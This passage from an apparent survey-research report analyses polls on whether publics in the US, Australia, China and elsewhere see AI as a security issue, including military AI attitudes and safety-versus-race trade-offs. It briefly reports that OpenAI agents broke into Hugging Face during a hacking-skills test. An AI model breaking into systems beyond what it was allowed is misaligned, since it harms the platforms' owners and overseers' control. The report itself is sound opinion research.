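The clearest evidence of growing worry is a recent rise in a yearly survey by Gallup and Bentley University, which asks whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% chose "more harm than good" in 2026, up from 31% in 2025. Two samples of 1,000 would be enough to detect a rise of that size. The figure was 40% in the first survey, in 2023, so comparing only the first and last surveys would miss both the earlier fall and the recent rise.

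Young adults are an exception. The share of those aged 18 to 29 who saw more harm than good was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, the highest of the four years.

At least some of this seems to be about work. Over the same year, the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 73% to 79%, and from 62% to 75% among 18- to 29-year-olds. Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the second wave of its survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project. The June 2026 survey of 3,152 adults found that trust in AI was low and largely unchanged since 2025, but that optimism about AI's effect on the economy, productivity and jobs had fallen. Neither survey shows why individuals became more negative, but the measures that changed were mostly economic.

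The increase doesn't seem to have continued through 2026. Quinnipiac University found in September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, and described this as little changed from its March poll. Quinnipiac's figure is probably higher than Gallup's because Gallup offers "equal amounts" as an answer, which 52% chose in 2026. In the Annenberg surveys, the share expecting AI's overall effect on the country to be negative went from 41.9% in February and March to 39.5% in June and July, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of the souring may have taken place before the spring of 2026, but that is only a guess because it combines three differently worded questions.

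### Political salience

A question Gallup regularly asks Americans measures salience much better: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Interviewers don't suggest any answers, and people can name more than one problem.

In Gallup's monthly surveys from January to July 2026, 1% of respondents named "Advancement of computers/technology" as the most important problem in April, and less than half a percent did in each of the other six months (Gallup, 2026). In July, that was fewer than six of the 1,200 people surveyed. National security got 1% or 2% each month, and China reached 1% only in June. By comparison, 28% named the government or poor leadership in July, and 12% named immigration. Gallup's running table of results, *Most Important Problem*, shows technology at or below 1% and national security at or below 2% through September.

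Gallup has no separate category for AI, so it may count someone who fears losing a job to AI under unemployment, and someone who fears Chinese hackers under China or national security. But technology, unemployment, national security and China together total only about 6% even in June, the highest month, and most of those people were presumably not talking about AI. A few more could be in the "other" category. Concern about AI could therefore have increased slightly without being visible in these numbers, but not by a large amount.

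Answers to the question do change with events. In February 2026, less than half a percent of Americans named war in the Middle East. After the United States went to war with Iran, 5% named it in March and 8% in April, before the share fell to 3% by July. The share naming immigration fell from 20% to 8% between February and May. Almond drew the wrong conclusions about people's beliefs from such swings, but a measure of salience should pick them up. If even 5% of Americans had come to see AI as a leading national worry, the answers would very likely have shown it.

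Most people know about AI but put other issues first, as they did with the atomic bomb in 1946. In the summer of 2026, 76% of Annenberg's respondents had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with 78% a few months earlier, so lack of attention does not explain why they rank it lower.

### Security and the race with China

The closest thing to a repeated security question comes from the Reagan Institute, a policy organization that promotes "peace through strength" and usually polls Americans twice a year. Its *U.S. National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2026) asked how concerned people were about China developing AI more advanced than America's. In June 2025, 78% were extremely or somewhat concerned, compared with 75% a year later.

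Only half of the 1,254 people in the 2026 survey got this question. A difference would have to exceed 4 points to be statistically significant even before weighting, so the fall could easily be chance. The May 2024 question was about Chinese development of AI capabilities and didn't mention the United States, so including its 82% in a chart of the series could misleadingly suggest a steady decline of seven points.

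Concern about two other items on the same list also fell between 2025 and 2026, from 75% to 71% for China becoming the world's biggest economy and from 79% to 74% for its human rights violations. Worry about China in general seems to have eased slightly, which would have lowered the AI figure too. However, the same people answered all three items, so one unrepresentative sample could have produced the whole pattern. The AI item is about falling behind, so it measures the race frame.

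The Reagan Institute also asks people which country they see as the greatest threat to the United States. The share naming China rose from 21% in 2018 to 52% in November 2021 and was 48% in the fall of 2025, according to the institute's *US National Survey of Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2025). The next wave, the *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026), took place just after the midterm elections. Shafaq News' *Iran war loses ground with Americans as Israel support slips* (2026) reports that China's share had dropped to 36%.

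That fall is far too big to be chance, but it may not mean that people fear China less. Most people name only one country, and Iran rose by 10 points to 13% over the same period, so some may have switched from China to Iran. If worry about Chinese AI mostly follows people's view of China, as RAND's survey suggested, a public preoccupied with Iran might think about the AI race a little less. This is conjecture, since the AI question and the greatest-threat question were asked in different months.

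Security also includes using AI for defense, and opinion on that did shift between 2023 and 2025. The share of Americans who called integrating more AI into military systems a good idea rose from 20% in November 2023 to 27% in November 2025. The share who called it a bad idea fell from 27% to 24%, while nearly half said both times that it was too soon to say. The Reagan Institute's *2025 National Defense Survey* (2025) reports that about 1,250 people answered most of its questions. If the 2023 sample was similar in size, the 7-point rise is more than chance.

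Interviewers then told the same people that, according to military experts, AI could give the United States a strategic advantage over China. Support rose from 20% to 29% in 2023 and from 27% to 38% in 2025. The final figure was higher in 2025 mostly because people were more favorable before they heard the argument.

The rise may not have lasted. In *Jumătate dintre tinerii americani cred că statul Israel e inamic al SUA*, a Romanian newspaper article about the November 2026 survey, Vlădescu (2026) describes Americans as increasingly skeptical of using AI in the armed forces. The series tracks approval of only this one use of AI, so it can't show how many people think of AI mainly in military terms. People can also dislike military AI because they think it is dangerous, which is itself a view about security.

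There are better questions, but each has only one set of results so far. Vigers and Lall found in 2025 that 87% of Americans expect foreign governments to attack with AI, but Gallup's highlights from the June 2026 wave are about trust, training and the economy. Pew Research Center asked about American leadership in AI in a survey from June 22 to 28, 2026. Because this was shortly before a run of dramatic news, the survey would be a good baseline if Pew repeats it. Americans for Responsible Innovation made voters choose between a security reason and an economic reason to worry about China, and that question would also be a good baseline if repeated. If the security answer gained on the economic one in a second wave, that would be direct evidence of a change in framing.

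### Events and the polls around them

An event can change opinion briefly, and a yearly poll may miss the change. To connect a change to an event, a pollster needs one survey shortly before the event and another shortly after, preferably with no other big news in between.

Four events since the start of 2025 might have led more Americans to see AI as a security issue. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that many saw as a challenge to the American lead in AI. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In the autumn of 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi held summits with AI on the agenda.

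| Event | Repeated question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's release, January 2025 | US is "best in the world" at AI (Reagan Institute) | 24%, November 2024 | 24%, November 2025 |
| Restriction of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Technology is the most important problem (Gallup) | Under 0.5%, March 2026 | Under 0.5%, May 2026 |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | About the same, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 |
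| US–China summits, autumn 2026 | China is the greatest threat (Shafaq News for 2026) | 48%, November 2025 | 36%, November 2026 |

The DeepSeek comparison comes from a list of technologies that the Reagan Institute introduced as important for national security. The share of Americans calling the United States the best in the world at AI rose from 16% in 2023 to 24% in 2024 and stayed at 24% after DeepSeek's release. The share saying the country was not even one of the best went from 15% to 18%, about the smallest change such samples can detect. The survey after the release took place about nine months later, so a sharp reaction in February 2025 could have faded by then.

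The Mythos restriction is the event with the closest polls before and after it. Gallup's technology category reached 1% in April, but in a sample of this size, the difference between 1% and under half a percent can be a handful of people. The Annenberg surveys, conducted before and after April, show no significant change in expectations about AI's effect on the country. So Anthropic's announcement had no visible effect on salience or general worry. Neither survey repeated a question about security over that period, so they could have missed a rise in public awareness of AI-assisted hacking.

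The gap in the evidence is wider for the Hugging Face break-in. Quinnipiac's two polls were six months apart and span both the Mythos restriction and the break-in, so even if answers had changed, it would have been hard to attribute the change to either event. The question could also miss an effect, because someone who read about the break-in might become more afraid of attacks on banks or power grids and still expect AI to be useful at home. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) asked 2,051 adults more relevant questions between September 16 and 18. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people would use them to harm others. Without an earlier wave, these answers can't show whether the events of July changed opinion.

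The effect of the summits is the hardest to isolate. The drop in the share naming China as the greatest threat is the largest change in the table, and the later survey ran from November 4 to 12, after Trump and Xi had met in September. Friendlier relations may have contributed to the drop, but the previous survey was a year earlier, and the war with Iran came in between. Only a survey from late summer could separate the effect of the meeting from that of the war.

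A result of "no change" also doesn't rule out a small shift. Comparing two ordinary polls would usually miss a change of 3 points, or about eight million adults in the United States.

### What a panel would add

Most of these surveys interview new people each time, which causes much of the noise in comparing two polls. A panel interviews the same people again, which removes most of that noise and makes small changes easier to detect. If the correlation between people's first and second answers is 0.6, the smallest detectable change between two waves of 1,000 people falls from 4.4 percentage points to about 2.8, before weighting.

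The Annenberg Center interviewed a panel of 1,330 people in February and March 2026 and reinterviewed 1,241 of them in June and July. The share saying the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by 2.5 percentage points between the two full samples (95% confidence interval −2.1 to +7.2). Among people interviewed both times, it rose by 3.4 points (−0.3 to +7.1). The second interval is narrower but still includes zero, so there may have been no change.

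A panel can also reveal changes that cancel out in the totals. Suppose 100 people in a sample of 1,000 switch from seeing AI as a jobs issue to seeing it as a security issue, while another 100 do the reverse. Separate polls would show no change, although a fifth of the sample had changed its mind. Annenberg's data could include many such changes, since the correlation between people's two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that everyone kept their position. Part of the gap must come from careless answering or the non-attitudes that Converse described. Researchers need at least three waves to begin separating those from real changes of mind, which are more likely to last.

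A panel survey could have compared people who heard about the Hugging Face break-in with people who didn't. If security worries had grown only among those who heard, that would be decent evidence that the news had an effect, but not proof, because people who follow technology news differ in other ways and their views may have been changing anyway.

People drop out of panels, though Annenberg kept 93% of its respondents, and being interviewed about AI may make people more attentive to it. A panel also can't measure change on a question it doesn't repeat. Annenberg asked in its first wave how AI would affect US competition with China, but left the question out of the second.

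## How publics outside the United States see AI and security

Most of the surveys so far are American, and so is much of the research. Of the 251 studies that *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* covers, 28.3% concern the United States, compared with 8.4% for China and 6% each for Australia and Japan. In surveys from other countries, results vary with how the question describes AI. Australians ranked it at the top of a list of threats when the item described attacks that use AI. In 11 large economies, where the item was "robots and artificial intelligence", it ranked around the middle.

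### AI at the top of an Australian list

*No worries?* (Medcalf, Wilford and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys by the National Security College at the Australian National University, which reached more than 20,000 people between November 2024 and February 2026. In July 2025, the college asked 6,049 Australians to rate the seriousness of 15 possible threats to the country over the next ten years. "Use of artificial intelligence to attack Australian people or businesses" came first, with 77% calling it a moderate or major threat, compared with 75% for a severe economic crisis and 74% for disruption to critical supplies. A foreign military attack on Australia came last, at 42%.

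AI had also come first in November 2024, at 74%. The three-point rise since then is probably too big to be chance in samples of this size, but the college changed the answer options between the surveys. In 2024, people rated each item from 1 to 5, with only the ends of the scale labelled. In the later survey, they chose from options such as "moderate threat" and "major threat". Ratings rose for nearly every item, so the new labels may have caused some of the increase.

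The item covers any use of AI to attack Australians, from a criminal cloning a grandson's voice to steal from a pensioner to a foreign army shutting down a bank. The list also had no separate item for cyberattacks, so people who worried about hacking had few other ways to say so. In February 2026 the college asked about cyberattacks instead of AI, and 78% called them a moderate or major threat. Medcalf and colleagues note that people in their focus groups tended to treat AI and cyberattacks as one danger. The university's news site, ANU Reporter, described the weaponization of AI as the leading threat to national security, which fairly summarizes the ranking but sounds more military than the question did.

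Cyberattacks also ranked as the top threat in the 2025 poll by the Lowy Institute, a Sydney think tank, for the third year running. Medcalf and colleagues report that 65% of Australians gave them the poll's highest threat rating. Lowy's wording puts more emphasis on attacks by other states. Australians evidently worry about digital attacks by both governments and thieves, but neither poll shows how much of that worry is about AI.

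In an open question in November 2024, the college asked about 6,000 people what came to mind when they saw or heard the term "national security". The most common answers, at 41%, were general ideas of safety, protection or defense, and another 17% were about threats and risks in general. More specific answers included terrorism (15%), border control (14%), the military (12%) and cybersecurity (10%). AI is not among the seven themes in the published chart, so few people, if any, mentioned it. Pew's question about the risks of AI likewise produced no category for national security. People readily connect the two subjects when a pollster mentions both, but they seldom do so unprompted.

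### What Australians mean by security

Between May and October 2025, the college's staff also talked with more than 480 people in over 300 meetings across Australia (Medcalf, Wilford and colleagues, *Voices from across Australia*, 2026). Participants mostly understood national security as the peaceful continuity of daily life, and talked about fuel, food, water, freight, health services and trust between neighbors. They acknowledged the danger of war but felt it was remote, while they described AI-enabled scams as one of the threats they lived with daily. Some also worried about AI being used to deceive the public.

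These conversations can't show how common such views are. The participants included officials, members of parliament, emergency workers, business representatives and think tank experts, and people who agree to be consulted about national security are unusual. A childcare worker in the college's separate focus groups said he didn't think about Australia's national security at all.

But a representative survey had a similar result. When the college asked 6,013 Australians to choose the country's main aim for the next five years, 35% picked peaceful and safe communities, 26% economic prosperity, 23% democratic rights and freedoms, and only 15% strengthening Australia's security. The first and last options overlap considerably, since a country with poor security is unlikely to have safe communities for long. People seem to want the benefits of security but to find the word abstract or think of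 security as someone else's job. In the open question, a minority described national security as a means of surveillance and political manipulation.

So Australians see AI as a security threat, but mainly in the broad sense of the term. Someone who regularly gets scam calls claiming to be from the tax office has a reason to rate AI-enabled attacks as a major threat to Australia, even without any view about China's armed forces. These questions don't measure what people would give up to reduce the threat, whereas Singer's experiments in Britain and Taiwan did.

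Australians' ratings of threats can change quickly. The share calling a terrorist attack a moderate or major threat rose from 59% in July 2025 to 72% in February 2026, two months after an antisemitic attack at Bondi killed many people. The college did not ask about AI in the February survey, so it has no measure of how Australians responded to AI news over the same period.

### AI among 32 risks

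The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) is the broadest repeated comparison of public views across countries. The conference, an annual meeting of politicians and security officials, commissions surveys of about 1,000 people in each of 11 countries: the G7 (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan) and Brazil, China, India and South Africa. The latest surveys, in November 2025, covered 32 risks, including hostile countries, weapons, crime, climate change and "autonomous robots/artificial intelligence".

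Respondents answer five questions about every risk: how great it is for their country, whether it will grow over the next year, how much damage it would do, how soon it might happen, and how prepared the country is. The pollsters convert the answers to scales from 0 to 10 on which higher always means worse, so a high score on the last one means poor preparation. They then add the five averages and double the total:

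score = 2 × (overall risk + trajectory + severity + imminence + unpreparedness).

If a country's averages for AI were 6, 6, 7, 6 and 5, the score would be 60 out of 100. If its government then persuaded people that it was well prepared, and the last average fell from 5 to 3, the score would drop to 56 even though people thought AI was just as dangerous as before. The index therefore measures something closer to how exposed people think their country is than to fear alone.

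The table shows where AI ranked in each group of countries. The 2024 figures are from the Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2025* (2025), which listed 33 risks because it still included the coronavirus pandemic.

| Countries | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 29th | 22nd | 17th |
| Brazil, China, India and South Africa | 23rd | 17th | 18th |

In the G7, AI has climbed from near the bottom of the list to the middle. In the other four countries, most of the rise had happened by 2024. Some of this movement comes from other risks falling. A future pandemic dropped 18 places in the G7 ranking between 2021 and 2025, but this raised each risk it passed by only one place, and AI gained 12. A rise this steady probably reflects growing concern about AI relative to other dangers. People may not have become more worried about AI in absolute terms, because respondents in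 most countries rated most risks as less serious in 2025 than in 2024.

The top three risks for the G7 in 2025 were cyberattacks, an economic or financial crisis, and disinformation campaigns from enemies. AI could make all three worse. A German who expects Russia to flood an election with fake videos can express that fear under disinformation, Russia or AI, and probably thinks of AI last. AI came first in the Australian survey, where the AI item named an attack and there was no item for cyberattacks. Because the surveys offered different items, people with the same opinions could easily have produced both results.

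The Munich item is also vague about what would go wrong. It asks how bad the damage would be if a risk "were to happen", which makes sense for a cyberattack but not for artificial intelligence, which already exists. Respondents have to imagine the harm themselves, and they could be thinking of mass unemployment, a robot army or a chatbot that nobody can switch off. A rise in AI's rank is therefore evidence that concern is growing, but not necessarily that people see AI as a security issue.

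Many people in these countries think of other countries when considering national threats. In November 2024, people in Britain ranked Russia as the top risk, and people in Japan ranked China second.

### Nine publics on military AI

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) examines what people think of military AI and which of their other opinions best predict those views. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online for the study, 1,000 in each of nine countries, between late January and early March 2026. The researchers registered their hypotheses beforehand, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

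The researchers compared three explanations for attitudes toward military AI. People might judge it as they judge AI in general, so those who like the technology also like its military uses. They might think first of "killer robots" and object to machines deciding who dies. Or they might treat it as a question about military force, with hawks in favor and doves against.

Respondents rated how appropriate six uses were, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). Three of the uses don't directly involve killing:

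- analyzing satellite images to find enemy supply routes
- recommending safe evacuation routes during combat
- controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications

The other three do, or lead directly to it:

- identifying targets for future air strikes
- suggesting ways to attack during combat
- running a defense system that detects and destroys enemy units with no human intervention

Other questions measured attitudes that might explain these ratings. Four statements covered AI's benefits, such as economic growth, and four covered its risks, such as job losses and loss of control. Three measured moral opposition to autonomous weapons, and four measured hawkishness, such as the belief that war is sometimes necessary to protect a country's interests. The table gives average scores out of 7.

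| Country | All six uses | Autonomous lethal system | AI benefits | AI risks | Hawkishness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.39 | 4.98 | 5.24 | 4.56 | 5.27 |
| Taiwan | 5.30 | 5.06 | 5.00 | 5.12 | 4.30 |
| Spain | 5.15 | 4.87 | 4.69 | 5.28 | 4.27 |
| Italy | 5.00 | 4.65 | 4.45 | 4.99 | 3.72 |
| France | 4.97 | 4.42 | 4.25 | 5.43 | 4.80 |
| United States | 4.88 | 4.31 | 4.55 | 5.30 | 4.89 |
| Germany | 4.83 | 4.15 | 4.25 | 4.91 | 4.02 |
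| Finland | 4.79 | 4.22 | 4.11 | 5.07 | 4.81 |
| United Kingdom | 4.61 | 3.89 | 4.37 | 5.39 | 4.94 |

Support was moderate in all nine countries, and the autonomous lethal system was the least popular use in each. Support for that system fell below 4, the midpoint of the scale, only in Britain (the paper mistakenly gives the midpoint as 3.5). People in every country also preferred the non-lethal uses to the lethal ones.

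The averages may slightly overstate support, because many people gave no rating. In France, 28.5% said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6% in China. People who saw fewer benefits in AI, or who objected to autonomous weapons on principle, were more likely to leave all six unrated and would probably have given lower scores.

### Which attitudes predict support

To separate the explanations, Jungherr and colleagues fitted a regression model, which estimates how support changes with one attitude when the others stay the same. The model gives each country its own starting level and also takes account of age, sex and education. Missing answers were a problem for the averages, but here the researchers filled them in by statistical estimation, 20 times over, and combined the results. Leaving out the background characteristics, the model is roughly:

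support = country level + 0.45 × AI benefits + 0.17 × hawkishness + 0.10 × AI risks + 0.10 × confidence in international rules − 0.01 × moral opposition − 0.02 × trust in major powers.

If two Germans differ only in their view of AI's benefits, with one scoring 6 and the other 3, the model predicts that the first will be 3 × 0.45 = 1.35 points more favorable to military AI. If they differed by the same amount in hawkishness instead, the predicted gap would be about half a point. A difference only in moral opposition to autonomous weapons would produce almost no gap.

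Some attitudes vary more than others within the population, so the researchers also calculated the change in support associated with a difference of one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) in each attitude. This was 0.63 points for AI benefits, 0.23 for hawkishness, 0.13 for AI risks and −0.02 for moral opposition. All the predictors together, including background characteristics, accounted for about 39% of the variation in support.

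Moral opposition to killer robots matters more when support for the autonomous lethal system is analyzed separately. In that analysis, opposition one standard deviation higher went with support 0.17 points lower, though AI benefits were still the strongest predictor, at 0.74. People's objection to killer robots seems real, but it doesn't extend to uses involving satellite images or evacuation routes.

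The averages in the table fit the same pattern. Britons are among the most hawkish of the nine publics but support military AI the least. Italians are the least hawkish and rank fourth in support. Finland has a long border with Russia and a fairly hawkish public, but Finns see the fewest benefits in AI, and only Britons are less supportive of its military use. Nine countries are too few to prove much, and only about 5% of the variation in support is between countries rather than among people in the same country.

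People who see more risk in AI are slightly more favorable to its military use, the opposite of what Jungherr and colleagues expected. They suggest that some people may think their own army needs a dangerous technology because other armies will have it. This would be an effect of the security frame, and Gallup found a similar one when Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons after imagining that other countries had them. Jungherr and colleagues also suggest that people who rate both the risks and the benefits highly may just think AI is important.

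A more mundane explanation is that some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey. The benefit and risk items all ask people whether they agree with a statement, and those who agree readily might also call more uses of AI appropriate. This habit could produce a small positive association for risks and hide a small negative one for moral opposition, which the researchers measured the same way. It can't easily explain why the association for benefits is almost five times as large as the one for risks, since both sets of questions have the same format.

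The results suggest that most people judge military AI mainly as AI and only secondarily as a matter of force. If so, the security frame has less influence than one might expect, even when every question mentions enemies, combat or air strikes. This interpretation is uncertain for two reasons. The benefit items include AI helping governments manage crises and helping humanity address threats to its existence, so a high score doesn't solely reflect approval of everyday uses such as chatbots. The study also surveyed each person only once, so it can't show that liking AI causes support for its military use.

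There was also little sign that people saw military AI as a race with China. Jungherr and colleagues asked how far people trusted China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly. Support for military AI was slightly higher among people who distrusted Russia in Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, and among people who trusted the United States in Britain and America. If people favored military AI because they feared falling behind China, those who distrust China should have been more supportive, but trust in China made no clear difference anywhere, including Taiwan and the United States.

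### Chinese opinion

The most detailed survey of Chinese views on the dangers of AI is old and covers an unusual group. In April 2024, Corvino and Li (*Survey*, 2024) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua University and Peking University, the country's two most prestigious universities. About 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm, and 85.3% wanted the government to regulate it. Only 17% were worried that AI could eventually threaten the human race. The students ranked surveillance or loss of privacy as the top risk of AI and put increased political tension further down the list.

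On the question closest to national security, 60.7% of the students disagreed that AI would be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States, and 25.7% agreed. Most therefore saw the rival country as a necessary partner, a view that fits neither the race frame nor the usual security frame. But these students are a tiny elite, they answered before many of the models now in use were released, and their answers to this question matched their government's position.

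The surveys with broader Chinese samples are newer but have fewer questions about AI as a threat. In the nine-country survey from early 2026, Chinese respondents gave the highest average score for AI's benefits and the lowest for its risks. They were also the most hawkish public and the most favorable to military AI. They were less worried than Americans that unchecked AI could threaten human survival, but they didn't dismiss the danger. Their average score on that statement was 4.89 out of 7, compared with 5.59 in the United States. The students' 17% seems lower, but the two surveys differ too much in wording and sample to show a change since 2024.

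In the Munich surveys, the Chinese public's views on security in general differed from those of other publics. In the 2024 wave, its top risks included the United States, biological weapons and nuclear weapons, none of which ranked first in any other country. Its scores were also very low. The United States ranked first with 42 points out of 100, compared with 82 for the top risk in Brazil, extreme weather and forest fires. Only 7% of Chinese respondents felt their country was unprepared for the risk from the United States.

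Perhaps the Chinese feel safe, but they may also be careful about what they tell pollsters, because calling the country unprepared means criticizing the government. The Munich Security Conference warns that people in autocracies may not feel free to express their views and advises caution with the Chinese results. Corvino and Li had the same worry about their students, who answered anonymously but had to give their ID on WeChat, the main Chinese messaging app, to get paid.

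Censorship can also affect sincere answers. Someone who has never read a critical article about the army's use of AI may see nothing wrong with it. Anonymity would not change that answer, because it is the person's real opinion, though one formed from restricted information.

Comparing Chinese respondents' answers with one another is safer than comparing their scores with those from other countries. Chinese respondents gave their own country an average of 6.17 out of 7 for behaving responsibly in the world, while Americans gave theirs 4.64. Fear of answering candidly could easily inflate the Chinese figure. It is less likely to explain why Chinese respondents, like those elsewhere, rated the autonomous lethal system below the other five uses. If they had simply approved of whatever the army does, all six scores would have been about the same.

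Researchers could also use a list experiment. They would give one random group four harmless statements and another group the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "China is not prepared for an attack using AI". Respondents would say only how many statements they agreed with, not which ones, so they could answer candidly. The difference between the two groups' average counts would estimate the share who agree with the sensitive statement. The method needs large samples.

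### Translation and comparability

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security, an ambiguity that Singer noticed and that would remain even if people could speak completely freely. English speakers who work on AI usually distinguish the two. AI safety means preventing harm from the system itself, such as a model that gives dangerous medical advice or escapes human control. AI security means protecting against hostile people, such as spies who steal a model or hackers who use one. *Rengong zhineng anquan*, literally "artificial intelligence *anquan*", can mean either.

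Corvino and Li quote a 2024 Chinese Communist Party document that calls for oversight systems for *rengong zhineng anquan*, which they translate as "AI safety". Another translator could write "AI security" without making an obvious mistake. This ambiguity could distort a poll that asked people in the United States and China whether AI security is an urgent problem. An American thinking of Chinese hackers and a woman in Chengdu thinking of a self-driving taxi that nearly hit her might both say yes. The pollster would report that both publics see AI as a security issue, even though the Chinese respondent was worried about safety.

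Researchers usually check a translation by having a second person translate it back. This wouldn't reveal that *anquan* can mean "safety" as well as "security", because the second translator, seeing a question about threats, would probably choose "security". Adding "national", as in *guojia anquan*, removes much of the ambiguity, but the Chinese government uses that term very broadly. It is better to avoid the word and describe the danger, for instance a foreign government using AI to cut off the electricity.

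German *Sicherheit* and Spanish *seguridad*, like the Chinese word, mean both safety and security. Even English speakers don't always distinguish the two, as the Australians' answers to the open question showed.

The nine-country study avoids the worst of this problem by asking about particular uses of AI, but translation still affects the results' comparability. Ipsos translated the German questionnaire into English and then from English into the other languages, and had separate linguists review the translations. In English, one hawkishness item describes the use of military force as "never justified". The Chinese version omits "never", which makes it easier to agree with. Respondents in all nine countries also judged whether AI helps parties communicate with voters, which means something rather different in a country without competitive national elections.

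Jungherr and colleagues tested whether their scale for military AI worked the same way in all nine places they studied. It passed the test for comparing associations, which requires that answers about each of the six uses reflect a person's underlying attitude about equally well in every place. It failed the stricter test for comparing averages, which requires that people with the same attitude give the same scores wherever they live. When they treated lethal and non-lethal uses as two separate scales, the result was just inside the usual limit.

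It is fairly safe to say that people who like AI also tend to support military AI in both China and Britain. The 0.78-point gap between the two countries' average support is less certain, because some of it may come from differences in how people in each country use a seven-point scale. The same doubt applies more strongly to the Munich scores, because each country's score depends on five such scales added together.

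## Poll questions that set safety rules against the race with China

Opponents of strict AI regulation in the United States often argue that it would let China take the lead. Several pollsters have tested that argument by asking people to choose between safety and national leadership, and most found a clear majority for safety. But in September 2026 one poll found Americans split, and another found that most want AI development to slow down and also want the country to develop AI faster than China. These results conflict less than they seem, because the questions present different trade-offs and many people don't accept that they have to choose.

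### Four polls

In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, polled 1,040 Americans. TIME reports that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to "moving forward on AI as fast as possible" so that America would be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Asked how the United States should use its advantage in the race, half wanted to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, through safety restrictions and "aggressive testing requirements". Another 23% wanted to build powerful AI as fast as possible to outpace China.

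TIME describes the careful approach in the first question as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. Both options therefore offered to protect the country, and someone very worried about China could have picked either. The 75% result shows that people preferred one security argument to another, not that they put safety ahead of security.

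The polling company Change Research asked a more direct question in April 2026. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter regulation of AI, even if it meant potentially ceding the American lead to China. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than Democrats or independents, but more of them still favored it than opposed it. In the company's March 2025 poll of 2,299 registered voters, majorities across party lines preferred stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive globally.

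Caution drew less support in a Politico poll published in mid-September 2026. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk. Many people, particularly President Trump's voters, also prioritized staying ahead of other countries, including China.

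In the CBS and YouGov poll from the same week, most people thought the United States needed to develop AI to be competitive and had to do so faster than China, according to CBS News. Very few wanted to stop AI completely, but people generally preferred to slow it down, and more wanted the government to restrict AI than to promote it.

Taken at face value, the polls suggest that voters were willing to give up the lead over China in April. In mid-September they were undecided about giving it up, yet in another result from the same week they wanted to keep the lead while slowing down.

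### Why the results differ

The date is unlikely to explain the difference. The Change Research and Politico polls were five months apart, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in between, which should have made people more cautious, if anything. A large majority still favored safety in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that also ended on September 20, within days of the other two. In that poll, 73% thought it more important for the country to ensure that AI is developed safely and responsibly, and 23% thought it more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world (The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

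The type of sample doesn't explain much either. Change Research interviewed registered voters, and CBS and Reuters interviewed adults in general, but both kinds of sample have produced large majorities for caution. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in December 2025, 8 in 10 of 1,001 registered voters favored a careful approach to manage potential risks to the United States. The other 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China.

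Part of the gap between Change Research and Politico may come from how people describe numbers, since a reporter could reasonably call 53% to 47% either a majority or a split.

The wording is a better explanation. Two polls from 2025 are a useful comparison because the drawback they described did not involve other countries. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports on Gallup's survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, where the drawback of keeping safety rules was slower development. In the Axios Harris poll, covered in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), the drawback was delayed breakthroughs.

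| Poll | Cautious option | Competing goal or stated cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security | Slower development | 80% to 9% |
| Axios, 2025 | Create AI slowly and get it right the first time | Delayed breakthroughs | 77% to 23% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach to manage risks to the US | Staying ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% |
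| The Straits Times on Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Ensure AI is developed safely and responsibly | Staying ahead of the rest of the world | 73% to 23% |
| Swartz on Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter regulation | Potentially ceding the lead to China | Majority for regulation |
| Goddard on Politico, September 2026 | Slow down to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Potentially falling behind | Split |

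The Fox and Reuters questions presented two goals, and respondents could choose caution without agreeing to fall behind China. The Change Research and Politico questions made that tradeoff explicit. One of those two questions produced the only split result, which suggests that support for caution shrinks when the tradeoff is stated, but the six polls differ in too many other ways to prove it.

The cautious options also vary in how hard they are to reject. Hardly anyone favors developing a dangerous technology irresponsibly, but some people oppose slowing down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said that slowing AI development would be a good thing, 13% said it would be bad, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer. Since 73% had put safety first, at least 18% of the sample did so without endorsing a slowdown.

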